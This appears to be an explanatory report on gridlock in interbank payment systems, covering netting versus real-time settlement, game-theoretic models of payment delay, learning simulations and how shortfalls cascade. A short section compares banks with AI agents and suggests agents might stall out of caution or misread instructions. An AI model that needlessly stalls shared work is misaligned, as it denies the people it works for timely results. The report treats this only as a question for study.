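# Payment system gridlock and coordination failure among AI agents

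## What is payment gridlock?

Payment gridlock is a stoppage in a system through which banks pay one another. It occurs when queued payments cannot settle because each depends on money from another payment in the queue. The banks may all be solvent, and the system may hold enough money to settle the payments together, but none of them can go first. The systems at risk carry very large sums. FRFS, the Federal Reserve's payment services business, put the average daily flow through Fedwire, one of the two main American systems for large payments, at more than $4.7 trillion in July 2025. According to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*, the British system, CHAPS, handles 0.4% of the country's payments by number but 91% of sterling payments by value, and it settles the equivalent of a year's gross domestic product every nine working days.

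### From netting to real-time settlement

*Settlement Risk in Large Value Payments Systems* (1997) gives the example of a Californian insurance company that buys $20 million of Treasury bonds from a Wall Street securities firm. The two companies use different banks, so the insurer pays its own bank, that bank pays the securities firm's bank, and the second bank pays the firm. Gridlock concerns the payment between the two banks. Both normally hold accounts at the central bank, which moves $20 million from the first bank's account to the second's. Once the central bank has recorded the transfer, the payment is final and nobody can revoke it.

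The transfer that settles a payment can come hours after the message that orders it. In the 1980s most large-value systems delayed settlement on purpose so that they could use netting. The operator, the body that runs the system, collected payment orders all day, added up what each bank owed and was owed, and settled only the differences in the evening. Suppose bank A owes bank B 15, B owes C 20, and C owes A 25. The debts total 60. After netting, B and C each pay in 5 and A receives 10, so 10 units of money settle all three debts.

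The weakness shows when a bank fails before the evening. The standard account of the problem is *Real-Time Gross Settlement Systems* (1997), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. In some netting systems, the operator would delete some or all of the payments to and from the failed bank, then recalculate everyone's position. If C fails in the example and the operator deletes its payments, A has to pay 15 to B instead of receiving 10. A may also have credited its customers during the day with the 25 it expected from C, and it may not be able to get that money back. If A then cannot pay, B goes short as well, although its own finances were sound that morning.

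According to *Auction-based liquidity saving mechanisms* (Ates, Bech and colleagues, 2025), central banks came to see this danger after the German bank Herstatt failed in 1974. The growth of payment values in the 1980s made it harder to tolerate. Cheaper computing then made real-time gross settlement (RTGS) practical. An RTGS system settles each payment individually, immediately and finally, provided the paying bank has the money or credit to cover it. Exposures between banks therefore do not build up through the day, and no payments have to be unwound if a member fails. By 1997 every country in the Group of Ten except Canada had an RTGS system or planned to have one running within the year. Netting is still used, and in a survey of 82 jurisdictions, Lammer, Leppanen and Semorile (2026, *Enhancing cross-border payments step by step*) counted 58 deferred net settlement systems alongside 82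 RTGS systems.

RTGS needs far more liquidity than netting does. Liquidity is money or credit that a bank can use to settle payments now. A solvent bank can be short of it at eleven in the morning and have plenty at three. In *Gridlock Resolution in Payment Systems*, Morten Bech of the Danish central bank and Kimmo Soramäki of the Bank of Finland used real payments to calculate how much liquidity each method would have needed. In Denmark, in the last three months of 1999, netting everything at the end of the day would have taken 10.7% of the value of the day's payments, on average, while settling every payment the moment it arrived would have taken 37.2%. The Finnish figures for late 2000 were 4.3% and 27.4%. Bech and Soramäki attribute the lower Finnish figures partly to the smaller membership, 13 banks against 146 account holders in Denmark, because money that circulates among fewer members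 returns to each of them sooner.

### Where the money comes from

A bank in an RTGS system can draw on four sources of liquidity: its balance at the central bank, intraday credit (which the central bank lends within the day), loans from other banks, and incoming payments from other banks. Loans between banks only move around money that the system already holds.

Incoming payments are the cheapest of the four sources and usually the largest. *Gridlock Resolution in Interbank Payment Systems* (Bech and Soramäki, 2001) reports that they covered about 70% of the gross liquidity need in TARGET, the network that linked the European Union's RTGS systems. *Intraday liquidity around the world* (Alexandrova Kabadjova, Badev and colleagues, 2023) used payment records from nine jurisdictions for 2003 to 2020 and found that the money banks put in from their own balances or borrowed from the central bank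 averaged 15% of the value of the payments they made. Money received from other banks earlier in the day funded the rest.

This recycling varies widely between countries. British banks made 13 units of payments for each unit of their own liquidity, while Danish banks made 2.5. The British system therefore needs less liquidity to make the same payments, but it also depends more on every bank continuing to pay, since a bank that plans to pass on what it receives has little else to use if the receipts stop.

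Central banks could in principle remove the difficulty by lending banks as much as they wanted during the day, without fees or collateral. But that would shift the risk of a bank's failure to the central bank, so central banks require collateral or charge a fee. This makes liquidity costly, so banks have a reason to wait for incoming payments before sending their own.

Gridlock matters less when banks have ample liquidity. Around 2001 the Danish central bank did not regard it as a major problem, because Danish banks held large stocks of bonds that they could pledge for credit, and they settled close to 80% of their payments by noon on a normal day. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks greatly increased the reserves in the banking system, and payments settled earlier in the day. Ates and colleagues doubt that such easy conditions will last. They also point to new entrants: stablecoin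 systems, which require users to fund payments in advance, and non-bank payment firms, which may have no right to intraday credit or too little collateral to get it.

### Three banks in a circle

Bech and Soramäki explained the condition using the same three debts as in the netting example above. Bank A must pay B 15, B must pay C 20, and C must pay A 25. Only the banks' opening balances change.

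Bank A starts with 15 in its account, B with 5 and C with 10. Only A can pay at first. It sends its 15 to B, which leaves A with nothing and B with 20. B pays the 20 to C, which then has 30 and pays A its 25. A ends with 25, B with nothing and C with 5. The three banks can settle debts of 60 with 30 units of money, one payment at a time, provided A pays first.

If 5 moves from A to B, each bank holds 10. The total is still 30 and the debts are the same, but A must pay 15, B 20 and C 25, so none of them can pay first. This is gridlock. Every bank has enough to meet its obligations once it receives what it is owed, but the rule that payments settle one at a time blocks them all. If the central bank instead books all three payments at the same instant, A ends with 20 (10, less 15, plus 25), and B and C each end with 5.

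In the third version, B starts with 0 instead of 10, so the balances are 10, 0 and 10. Again no bank can pay first, but this time the banks are in deadlock, because settling the payments together would leave B 5 below zero. B needs at least 5 more for the three payments to settle together. For them to settle one by one, A also needs 5 more, which brings the balances back to the 15, 5 and 10 of the first version.

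| Opening balances (A, B, C) | Can any bank pay on its own? | Balances if all three payments settle together | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 5, 10 | Yes, A can start the circle | 25, 0, 5 | No queue |
| 10, 10, 10 | No | 20, 5, 5 | Gridlock |
| 10, 0, 10 | No | 20, −5, 5 | Deadlock |

The first two rows contain the same amount of money, but it is distributed differently, so the total would not reveal the jam. The BIS made the same point in 1997 with four banks that hold 100 between them and have 60 of payments waiting. If each bank starts the day with 25, only one is short, by 5. If one bank starts with all 100 and has no payments waiting to go out, the other three are stuck.

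Payments can gridlock even when every firm's debts equal its claims. *Balancing the Payment System* (Fleischman and Dini, 2020) describes a ring of firms in which each owes the next the same amount. These debts could be cancelled without any money. But if the firms act independently and see only their own bills, one of them has to borrow to make the first payment, which then passes around the ring and back to the borrower. Someone who can see all the debts can cancel them without a loan. In banking, this is usually the operator of a central queue, who uses algorithms to search it.

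### Gridlock, deadlock and circular wait

The official definition, which central banks adopted in 1993 and the BIS's *Glossary* (2003) repeats, is broader than the three-bank example suggests. Under this definition, gridlock can arise when some transfers fail for lack of money or securities and the failure stops "a substantial number of other instructions from other participants". The definition describes a symptom, a blockage that spreads, and covers both the second and third versions of the example. It also covers the four-bank case, where nobody can tell whether joint settlement would help without knowing which bank owes which.

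Bech and Soramäki narrowed the term so that it would pick out a cause. They call a queue gridlocked when the requirement to settle payments one at a time is what blocks it, and deadlocked when the shortage of liquidity is. In their formal version, take any set of queued payments and write, for each bank *i*, *B* for its balance including any credit line, *S* for what it would send and *R* for what it would receive. The set can settle jointly if

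*Bᵢ* − *Sᵢ* + *Rᵢ* ≥ 0 for every bank *i*.

The queue is in gridlock if it contains at least one such set, and in deadlock if it contains none. Deadlock can also follow gridlock, when the operator settles one set and the remaining payments cannot settle.

A second requirement is that the operator settle each bank's payments in the order the bank has ranked them, often by time of arrival. Suppose a bank with 10 in its account has a payment of 50 at the head of its queue and one of 5 behind it. The bank could afford the 5, but that payment has to wait. Under the formal definition, a queue that would clear only if the operator broke the banks' chosen order counts as a deadlock. So "deadlock" here means that banks have too little money to settle their payments in the required order, which is a slightly weaker condition than having too little to settle them in any order.

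New payments can end a deadlock, just as more money does. If the balances are again 10, 0 and 10 and C submits a new payment of 5 to B, settling all four payments together leaves A with 20 and both B and C with zero. The new payment has turned the deadlock into a gridlock, which joint settlement can clear without any bank borrowing.

The narrower definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, so from here on "gridlock" means that queued payments cannot settle one at a time but could settle together with the money already there. This can be hard to identify in practice, because a gridlocked queue looks the same as a deadlocked one until the operator searches for a set of payments that can settle together. The operator also cannot search payments it cannot see, and many banks hold payments in their own systems before sending them to the central queue. If enough banks do this, each waiting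 for the rest, the result is what the BIS described as a kind of self-imposed gridlock.

Computer scientists use "deadlock" differently. Their standard case is two programs that each lock a file and then need the other's file to continue. Neither releases its own file, so both wait indefinitely. This report calls this a circular wait. It is closer to payment gridlock than to payment deadlock, because everything the two programs need is already present, but neither program holds all of it. It differs from gridlock in that money debts can cancel out, whereas one of the programs has to give up its file.

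### Why compare banks with AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and takes actions for a user or a firm. It may write and run code, search for information, negotiate with another program or spend money. Aldasoro and Desai, in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested one on managing a bank's liquidity through the day. Groups of agents can be compared with banks even when no money is involved, because each agent may have to wait for another's output, as when one tests software that another writes, or for its turn to use a shared file, server or budget. Each also decides for itself when to act and when to wait, often without seeing what the others are waiting for. Fleischman and Dini's firms were in the same position, and they could not clear a ring of debts even though clearing it would have cost nothing.

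This resemblance may be only superficial. Banks delay payments because liquidity is costly, whereas an AI agent may wait out of caution or because it has misread its instructions. We therefore need evidence on whether groups of AI agents gridlock for the same reasons as banks, and whether central banks' remedies, such as central queues and rules on when to pay, also work for agents.

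## Why does a bank wait when it could pay?

A bank that delays a payment uses less of its own liquidity, and other banks have to supply part of the difference. In the three-bank example, A starts with 15, owes B 15 and can pay at once. If A waits, B, which has 5 and owes C 20, must either borrow 15 or delay too. If B borrows and pays, C can pay A the 25 it owes, and A can pay B from that money. A has then met its debt without using its own 15, while B has paid for a loan it would not have needed if A had paid first.

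Angelini (1998), in *An analysis of competitive externalities in gross settlement systems*, treated payment delay as an externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. Each bank weighs the liquidity it saves by waiting against the displeasure of its own customers, but ignores the borrowing and delay it causes at the banks waiting for its money. As a result, banks as a group delay more than is good for them. *Designing large value payment systems* (Markose, Alentorn and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "hidden queues" for the delayed payments that banks hold in their own systems.

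A bank saves little by delaying any one payment. Bech (2008), in *Intraday Liquidity Management*, estimated from American interest rates that tying up collateral costs 0.12% to 0.15% a year, or roughly $330 to $410 a day on $100 million. But delay within the day may cost even less, since many customers' contracts specify only the day of payment. Cash in hand also has other uses. In the model of *Strategic Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks* (2026), banks choose what fraction of their debts to pay early and face a temporary need for funds before the rest fall due, which the cash they keep can help meet.

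### Two banks that owe each other a dollar

*The intraday liquidity management game* (Bech and Garratt, 2003) models the decision as a game between two banks. Bech later published a simpler version. At the start of the day, each bank has a customer's order to pay $1 to a customer of the other bank, and both banks' accounts are empty. Each bank decides whether to pay in the morning or in the afternoon without knowing what the other will do. A bank that pays before it has received anything borrows the dollar from the central bank. A bank that waits until the afternoon bears a delay cost *D*, because its customer may want compensation or go elsewhere.

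If the central bank lends free of charge, neither bank has any reason to wait. Under the policy common in Europe, the central bank lends against collateral, which the borrowing bank cannot use for anything else until it repays. This costs the borrower *C* for each half-day. If both banks pay in the morning, each has to borrow and bears *C*. If only A pays in the morning, nothing comes in by noon, so A has to renew its loan for the afternoon and bears 2*C*. B uses A's dollar to make its own payment and bears only the cost of delay, *D*. If both wait, each bears *D* and still has to borrow in the afternoon.

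The table gives the cost to A, then the cost to B. The figures in brackets are for *C* = 3 and *D* = 1.

| Collateralised credit | B pays in the morning | B pays in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| A pays in the morning | *C*, *C* (3, 3) | 2*C*, *D* (6, 1) |
| A pays in the afternoon | *D*, 2*C* (1, 6) | *C* + *D*, *C* + *D* (4, 4) |

Waiting saves A 2 whatever B does. If B pays early, waiting cuts A's cost from 3 to 1, and if B pays late, it cuts it from 6 to 4. B faces the same figures, so both wait and each bears a cost of 4, when it would have been 3 if both had paid early. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. In general, waiting saves *C* − *D* in both columns, so each bank does best to delay when collateral costs more than delay and to pay early when it costs less.

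The same table shows the size of Angelini's externality. When A switches from morning to afternoon, B's cost rises by *C*, here 3, whatever B has chosen. A gains only 2, so the pair together lose 1, which is the cost of the delay itself.

The Federal Reserve instead began charging a fee for overdrafts in 1994. In the model, a bank pays the fee *F* only if its account is overdrawn at noon or at the end of the day. If two banks pay each other in the same morning, the payments cancel and neither bank owes the fee. With a fee of 3 and a delay cost of 1, the costs are as follows.

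| Priced credit | B pays in the morning | B pays in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| A pays in the morning | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| A pays in the afternoon | 1, 3 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to pay early, A should pay early too, because that costs it 0 and waiting costs 1. If A expects B to wait, A should also wait, because that costs it 1 and paying early costs 3. Both banks paying early and both waiting are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither bank would want to change its choice on its own. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any one can leave and catch a hare.

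Both banks prefer the early equilibrium, but whether they reach it depends on trust. By paying early, A risks a fee of 3 to avoid a delay cost of 1, which is worthwhile only if A thinks the chance that B will also pay early is above two in three. A bank that doesn't know what the other will do and assumes even odds should therefore wait. The same is true in Bech's own example, where the fee is 5, the delay cost is 2, and the chance must be above three in five. At even odds, paying early is better only if the fee is less than twice the delay cost.

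A bank may delay even if it trusts the other bank to pay promptly. In Bech and Garratt's original version, a bank does not know whether the other has received any order that morning. A bank that pays early therefore risks the fee, because the other may have nothing to send. If the other has an order with probability *p*, the fee is 3 and the delay cost is 1, paying late is the only equilibrium when *p* is below two-thirds. Under priced credit, delay can also benefit the banks. If most orders arrive around noon and delay costs little, their joint costs are lower when they hold the morning's payments and let them offset the afternoon's. A bank may also hold payments back because it fears that the other bank has broken down, as the next section discusses.

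In a third case, the central bank lends nothing during the day, so banks must hold their own cash. If holding cash costs more than delay, each bank does best to do the opposite of the other. One bank must put in money for payments to start, and the bank that waits can then use that money for free. Bech notes that two banks could toss a coin or take turns, but the game itself doesn't determine who goes first.

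When a bank delays a payment, the risk can fall on the central bank rather than on another bank. Until 2006 the Federal Reserve gave free intraday credit to government-sponsored enterprises, such as the large American mortgage agencies, so that they could pay interest and redemptions on their securities. Investors received the money early in the morning, but some issuers did not cover the resulting overdraft until shortly before Fedwire closed. Bech models such an issuer as having lent its cash to a bank overnight. Repaying late costs the bank virtually nothing, since the issuer can overdraw free of charge, so the bank has no reason to hurry. The Federal Reserve carries the credit risk all day. In 2006 it began requiring issuers to fund these payments in advance.

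All these results depend on how the delay cost compares with the cost of liquidity, and nobody outside the banks can observe the delay cost. Bech concedes that little is known about it. A central bank can therefore use the model to learn which conditions would make banks wait, but not to learn whether its own system meets them.

### Banks that learn how much to post

Real systems have many more than two members. In 2008 CHAPS had 15 direct participants and Fedwire more than 7,000. Bech analysed a game with three banks and found that delay was still the best choice under collateralised credit, however many of the others paid early. But with four banks, each owing a dollar to every other, there are 4,096 combinations of choices, so researchers turned to simulation for larger systems.

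Galbiati and Soramäki (2007), in *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems*, simulated 15 banks over many days. Each morning, every bank chooses how much liquidity to post, from 0 to 80 units, at a cost of 1 per unit. About 10,000 payments of one unit each then arrive at random times through the day, between random pairs of banks. A bank makes its payments in order of arrival while it has money and queues them when its account is empty. Each queued payment costs the bank an amount proportional to the wait. Because a bank never holds back a payment it can cover, it influences its delays only through the morning choice. If it posts less, it relies more on money coming in from other banks, and its payments may wait longer.

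The banks do not know at first how their choices affect their costs, so they begin by posting random amounts. Each bank records the average result for every combination of its own posting and the average posting of the others. It assumes that the others will post each level as often as they have so far, and it posts the amount it expects to give the best result that day. Galbiati and Soramäki ran the simulation 30 times for each delay cost, stopping each run once no bank had changed its posting for ten days in a row. All the runs reached that point.

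At the lowest delay cost, where delaying a payment for a whole day cost an eighth as much as a unit of liquidity, the 15 banks together posted about 50 units, or 0.5% of the value of the day's payments. At the highest, where it cost 512 times as much, they posted about 1,044 units, or 10.4%. Plotted against the delay cost on a logarithmic scale, the demand for liquidity forms an S, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. It is flat at the bottom because a bank with very little money can shorten its queue a great deal by adding a little more, and flat at the top because a bank that already pays everything promptly gains nothing from a larger balance.

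Delays grew much faster than liquidity shrank. If one bank runs out of money, the banks it owes receive less and may run out too, and so on. These chains get longer as each bank holds less money. Galbiati and Soramäki connect this pattern with what Angelini called deadweight losses.

The 2007 model showed what banks would do, but not whether they could have done better together. *An agent-based model of payment systems* (Galbiati and Soramäki, 2008) compares the amount banks learned to post with the equal amount per bank that would minimise their total costs. The two were close when the cost of delay was very low or very high. Across the wide range between, banks posted too little, because each counted only its own benefit from money that would also go on to settle other banks' payments. This is the same free riding as in the prisoner's dilemma, but only partial, since the banks still posted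 some money.

At the lowest delay cost, the 2008 simulation also reproduced the game without central bank credit. Banks switched between posting one unit (91.4% of the time) and posting nothing. Once a bank was confident enough that the others would each post a unit, it stopped posting its own. As more banks did this, payments slowed and posting became worthwhile again.

### Why larger systems need more money

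In the 2007 version, Galbiati and Soramäki kept total payments constant and spread them over more banks. This did not change the demand for liquidity when delay costs were low, but when they were high, a system of 50 banks needed 215% of the liquidity that 15 banks needed. Larger systems also had more delay for the same amount of liquidity.

Their explanation is based on how random payments add up. A bank's balance rises by one with each payment it receives and falls by one with each it sends. After *n* payments, the balance has typically moved by about √*n*, because many of the ups and downs cancel. When 50 banks handle the payments that 15 used to handle, each processes 30% as many, but its typical swing falls only to √0.3, or 55%, of what it was. If every bank holds enough to cover its typical swing, the system needs 50 × 0.55 units instead of 15, which is about 183% of the original amount.

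That explains most of the 215%, but the calculation assumes no queues, and the simulation had some. The same reasoning suggests why delays increase. A fixed sum divided among 50 banks leaves each with a smaller balance, and small balances run out more often even when the system as a whole has money to spare. Conversely, when two banks route their payments through one account, the swings in their balances partly cancel, so the merged account needs less money than two separate ones would.

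In the 2008 paper, Galbiati and Soramäki also tried adding banks while keeping each bank's number of payments constant. Larger systems again needed more liquidity per payment when delay was expensive. They suggest this is because a bank's receipts become less steady as the number of possible payers grows, so the bank relies more on its own money. They present both explanations as intuitions, since the flows are too complicated to solve exactly. Their simulations assume that every bank trades equally with every other, which is close to how CHAPS works but unlike Fedwire.

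### Reinforcement learning in a two-bank system

Castro, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payments Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, gave their banks much less to start from than Galbiati and Soramäki, who told theirs how to learn. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical cost or reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that did well. The two agents were small neural networks, not the language models discussed in a later section, and neither was told that another agent existed.

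Posting liquidity in the morning cost 0.1 per dollar, delaying a payment cost 0.2 per period, and borrowing from the central bank at the end of the day cost 0.4. In the simplest test, the day had two periods. Bank A had nothing to pay in the first and 0.15 in the second, while Bank B had 0.15 to pay in the first and 0.05 in the second. B received no money in time to use it, so its cheapest option was to post the full 0.2 it owed. A could post nothing and pay with the 0.15 it received from B. In 50 separate training runs of 50 simulated days each, the agents came close to these choices. A's costs fell to about zero and B's to about 0.02.

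A did not delay anything here, since B's money arrived before A's payment was due. Castro and colleagues then simulated a more realistic day of twelve hourly periods, using payments from 380 days of traffic between two members of Canada's large-value system. Both agents began by posting about half of their available collateral and learned to post less, especially A. The researchers also varied the delay cost. When they lowered it below 0.1, the price of morning liquidity, A learned to post even less and wait for B's payments. When they raised it, both agents posted more. As in the collateralised game, the turning point was where the delay cost equalled the cost of liquidity, although no one had given the agents the game or its solution.

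That agreement comes from a narrow test. Castro and colleagues let the agents learn only how much liquidity to post, and fixed their behaviour during the day so that each always sent as much as it could afford. In a separate exercise with ample free liquidity, the agents learned to send everything at once, as Bech's game with free credit predicts. The agents never learned both decisions together, and the tests left out loans between banks and payments too large to split. In the twelve-period version, the agents never settled on a single amount, probably because each kept changing the conditions the other was learning from.

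### Banks that meet every day

One objection to all these models is that real banks deal with one another every working day, so a bank that waits today can expect others to make it wait tomorrow. Bech analyses this for the collateralised game, assuming that each bank pays early as long as the other does but delays for ever after a single lapse. With *C* = 3 and *D* = 1, a bank that cheats bears a cost of 1 instead of 3 on the first day, but 4 instead of 3 on every later day, because both banks then delay. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the bank values a cost tomorrow at less than two-thirds of the same cost today.

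No bank discounts the future that steeply. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 99.99 cents today, and the threat would still work if collateral cost a thousand times as much as delay. In theory, then, daily contact can remove the prisoner's dilemma. But the game then becomes a stag hunt, in which permanent delay by both banks is also an equilibrium, because neither bank gains by paying promptly while the other keeps waiting.

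Retaliation also requires banks to recognise free riding. A bank that sends nothing all morning may be saving liquidity, or its customers may not have ordered any payments yet, and the other banks cannot see its internal queue. They also have to track what they send to each counterparty. Merrouche and Schanz (2009), in *Banks’ intraday liquidity management during operational outages*, studied how CHAPS banks behave towards a bank that can receive payments but cannot send any because of a technical failure. Such a bank can absorb money from the whole system if the others do not monitor their outgoing payments. Detecting a free rider requires the same monitoring and is harder because there is no visible failure.

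The simulations cannot show how much retaliation achieves, because their design excludes it. Galbiati and Soramäki's banks care only about the current day and see only the average of what the others posted, so they could not single out an offender. Castro and colleagues' agents carried no information about the other bank's conduct from one day to the next. Learning programs can sustain cooperation in other settings. In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which Castro and colleagues cite, two pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, but this took an average of 500,000 rounds of training, compared with 100 for the agents in the twelve-period payment test.

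Evidence from real systems is indirect, but it suggests that retaliation alone does not make banks pay much earlier. CHAPS had few enough members for each to watch the rest, yet it still adopted a formal rule on how much banks must send by set times. The Swiss evidence is rougher. Switzerland's RTGS system opened in 1987, but the central bank did not lend to banks within the day until the autumn of 1999. Before then, the same banks paid each other through the system every day but settled only about a third of each day's payments by noon. The share rose to about half after the lending began, according to figures from Heller, Nellen and Sturm that Bech reports.

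Some of the earlier delay was probably involuntary, because a bank with an empty account could not borrow from the central bank. Heller, Nellen and Sturm also attribute much of the fall in Swiss congestion between 1993 and 1999 to looser monetary policy, which led banks to hold larger balances. In both periods, payments moved sooner when liquidity became easier to get, while the banks dealt with each other as often as before.

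## How does one missing payment spread through the system?

A bank that receives less than it expected may in turn pay other banks less, for one of two reasons. In mechanical spreading, the bank doesn't have the money and cannot pay until more arrives. In precautionary spreading, it has the money but keeps it because the missing payment makes it fear a shortage later in the day.

How large the damage can become depends partly on why each bank pays less. Suppose bank A fails to send 10 to B. If B always pays as much as it can, its own payments fall by at most 10, and by less if it has cash to spare. The shortfall can delay payments at one bank after another, but it does not grow from one bank to the next. If B also decides to hold more cash than before, its payments can fall by more than 10, and the next bank then faces a bigger shortfall than B did.

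### When no money arrives

Beyeler, Glass and colleagues (2006), in *Congestion and Cascades in Payment Systems*, simulated mechanical spreading in isolation. The banks in their model make no choices. Each pays whenever it has money, queues payments when it has none, and uses any money it receives to send the next payment in its queue. In the 2007 version, the researchers call such banks "reflexively cooperative". Unlike in the two-bank game, no bank waits in the hope of using another's money, so every delay happens because the paying bank has no money.

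The model has 200 banks joined by 580 links. A bank pays only the banks it is linked to. As in real payment networks, a few banks have many links and most have few. Every payment is one unit. Customers order payments at random, and a bank gets more orders when its customers hold more deposits. When money flows out of a bank, its customers order fewer payments, so its position tends to drift back to where it started.

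The banks share a fixed amount of money at the central bank. A bank with *k* links starts with *l* × √*k* units, where *l* is a "liquidity factor" that the researchers set for the whole system. With *l* = 1, a bank with four links starts with 2 units, and with *l* = 250 it starts with 500. The square root comes from the same arithmetic of random payments as in Galbiati and Soramäki's simulations.

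At a liquidity factor of 250, the number of payments settled in each interval closely followed the number that customers ordered. As the factor fell, more banks ran out of money and settlements stopped following orders. Between a factor of 100 and a factor of 0.1, the average delay grew roughly a hundredfold. The timing of settlement then depended less on customers' orders than on which banks had money.

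Settlement also came in bursts. When most accounts are empty, a new payment order usually goes to a bank that cannot pay, and the order joins that bank's queue. But if the order goes to a bank with money, that bank pays, and the recipient can use the same unit of money to send a payment from its own queue. This repeats until the money reaches a bank with nothing queued. Beyeler and colleagues call these bursts "settlement cascades", in which each payment frees the next one instead of blocking it.

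The average length of a burst follows from a simple balance. Let *P* be the probability that a new order reaches a bank with money, and *L* the average number of queued payments that such an order releases. Every order that reaches an empty bank adds one payment to the queues. The queues stop growing once the payments released match the payments added:

*P* × *L* = 1 − *P*, so *L* = 1/*P* − 1.

The average burst releases one queued payment if half of all orders reach a bank with money, and nine if only one order in ten does. The simulated averages closely matched this formula, although *P* had to come from the simulation itself. At factors below 100, a tenfold cut in liquidity made the average burst nearly seven times as long.

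Congestion also affected the banks' customers. A customer who orders a payment loses the deposit immediately, but the recipient cannot spend the money until the payment settles. At the lowest liquidity in the main simulations, the queues held about 2.7% of all deposits, and customers ordered about 2.7% fewer payments as a result.

Beyeler and colleagues then added a market that moves money between banks without increasing the total. Banks with more than their usual balance lend, and banks with less or with queued payments borrow. The amounts depend on how far each bank is from the average. With a liquidity factor of 1, even a slow market cut the number of queued payments by 49%, and a market a hundred times as responsive cut it by 95%. The loans never exceeded about 2% of the flow of payments. To keep the average delay as short as the average time between orders, the banks needed a liquidity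 factor of about 150 without a market and 8 with the responsive one.

Whether queues build up depends largely on timing. A bank that has paid out more than it has received will usually recover if it can wait long enough, but it gets into difficulty if its cash runs out first and the market is too slow to supply more. As in the three-bank circle, a small transfer to the right bank can help as much as a much larger increase in the system's total cash.

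But this market works so well partly because the banks in it always lend their surplus. A bank that fears running short may keep its surplus, and then the market could fail just when other banks need it most.

### When banks hold more back

In *Strategic Repayment and Latent Fragility in Financial Networks*, Hicham El Kaissi models banks that face a temporary need for funds, for example because a lender refuses to renew a loan or a trading partner demands more collateral. A bank that holds back money in the morning to cover this need recovers it in time to pay the debts it delayed.

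A bank that holds back cash pays interest on late debts and may damage its reputation, but if it keeps too little, it must later find emergency funding. It therefore adds to its reserve until the cost of delaying one more pound of payments equals the cost of emergency funding for that pound, multiplied by the chance of needing it. In El Kaissi's main examples, emergency funding costs 1.44 times as much as delay, so the bank keeps a modest reserve, with a 69% chance that the later need will exceed it. If delay costs at least as much as emergency funding, the bank keeps no reserve and pays all it can.

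A missed receipt leaves the bank with less cash. El Kaissi assumes that it can also increase the later need, since other lenders may cut their credit or ask for more collateral. The reserve the bank wants, *H*, is then

*H* = *h* + *v* × missed receipts,

where *h* is the reserve it wants when every receipt arrives and *v* is the extra amount it wants for each pound missing. It pays whatever cash it has above *H*, up to the full amount it owes. If its cash is below *H*, it pays nothing.

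If a bank that is paying only part of its debts receives one pound less, it has one pound less in cash and wants to keep *v* pounds more, so its payments fall by 1 + *v* pounds. Likewise, an extra pound received raises its payments by more than a pound.

In one of El Kaissi's examples, a bank owes 100, expects 80 from other banks and starts with 45 in cash. Its *h* is 7.64 and its *v* is 0.286. If all 80 arrives, it has 125, pays the full 100 and keeps 25. If only 65 arrives, it has 110, which is still enough to pay the full 100. But it now wants a reserve of 11.93 (7.64 + 0.286 × the shortfall of 15), so it pays 98.07 and delays 1.93.

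The bank missed 15 in receipts but cut its payments by less than 2, because with those receipts it would have ended the morning with 17.36 more than it wanted to keep. That surplus could absorb up to 13.5 in missed receipts. Each further pound missed cuts the bank's payments by about £1.29.

A shortfall can grow as it moves along a chain of banks that each have a *v* of 0.286, hold no surplus cash, and send all their payments to the next bank. If the first bank receives 10 less, it pays 12.9 less. The second bank then receives 12.9 less and pays 16.5 less. The growth stops at a bank that has enough surplus to absorb the shortfall, or at one that has already cut its payments to zero. It also slows when banks owe part of their debts to creditors outside the network, who pass nothing on.

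When debts run in loops, a shortage can return to the bank where it started. El Kaissi constructed a network of two dealers and four smaller banks that together owe £550 million in the morning. If they all paid as much as they could, they would delay 3.64% of it. When some of them hold precautionary reserves, they delay 12.74%. Of the extra 9.1 percentage points, 5.2 come from banks keeping money they could have paid. The other 3.9 come from banks that could not pay because they had not been paid themselves, so precaution at some banks causes shortages at others.

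### Full payment and a freeze from the same balances

That network has only one equilibrium, but El Kaissi shows that others can have several. The simplest case has two banks that each owe 80 to the other and 20 to outsiders. Suppose each starts with 29 in cash and has the same *h* and *v* as before. If each expects the other to pay in full, it expects to have 109, so it can pay the 100 it owes and keep 9, which is more than the 7.64 it wants. If each expects the other to pay nothing, it has only 29 but wants to keep 7.64 + 0.286 × 80, or 30.54, so it pays nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria because the banks' expectations are correct in each case.

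The freeze would be impossible if both banks paid all they could. Each would pay out at least its own 29, most of it to the other bank, which could then pay more, and the only consistent outcome would be full payment. When the banks hold precautionary reserves, the outcome depends on how much each expects the other to pay, as in the priced-credit version of the two-bank game. If both start with the same expectation and adjust in step, they move to full payment when they expect more than about 53% of debts to be paid, and they freeze when they expect less.

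For a larger network, El Kaissi gives two conditions, which must hold for every bank that owes money:

- A complete freeze is an equilibrium if the bank's opening cash is no more than *h* + *v* × all the receipts due to it.
- Full payment is an equilibrium if its opening cash plus all the receipts due to it is at least *h* plus everything it owes.

*v* appears only in the condition for a freeze. On a normal day, every receipt arrives and *v* has no effect on what banks pay, so a bank that would ignore a missed receipt looks the same as one that would respond sharply. A supervisor therefore cannot tell from a long record of full and prompt payment whether a freeze is possible. Records of defaults may not help either, since banks can freeze in the morning and still pay everything later.

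El Kaissi illustrates this with four banks. Two are dealers that owe each other £100 million and £95 million, along with smaller debts to others. The third, the correspondent, owes Dealer 1 £10 million and always pays. The fourth, a client of Dealer 2, needs £10 million from Dealer 2 to meet its own debt of £20 million. At 9 a.m. the four banks owe a total of £255 million, and their balances allow three equilibria.

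| Payments in £ million | Dealer 1 | Dealer 2 | Correspondent | Client | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Intermediate | 48.7 | 46.4 | 10 | 16.2 | 121.4 |
| Full payment | 115 | 110 | 10 | 20 | 255 |

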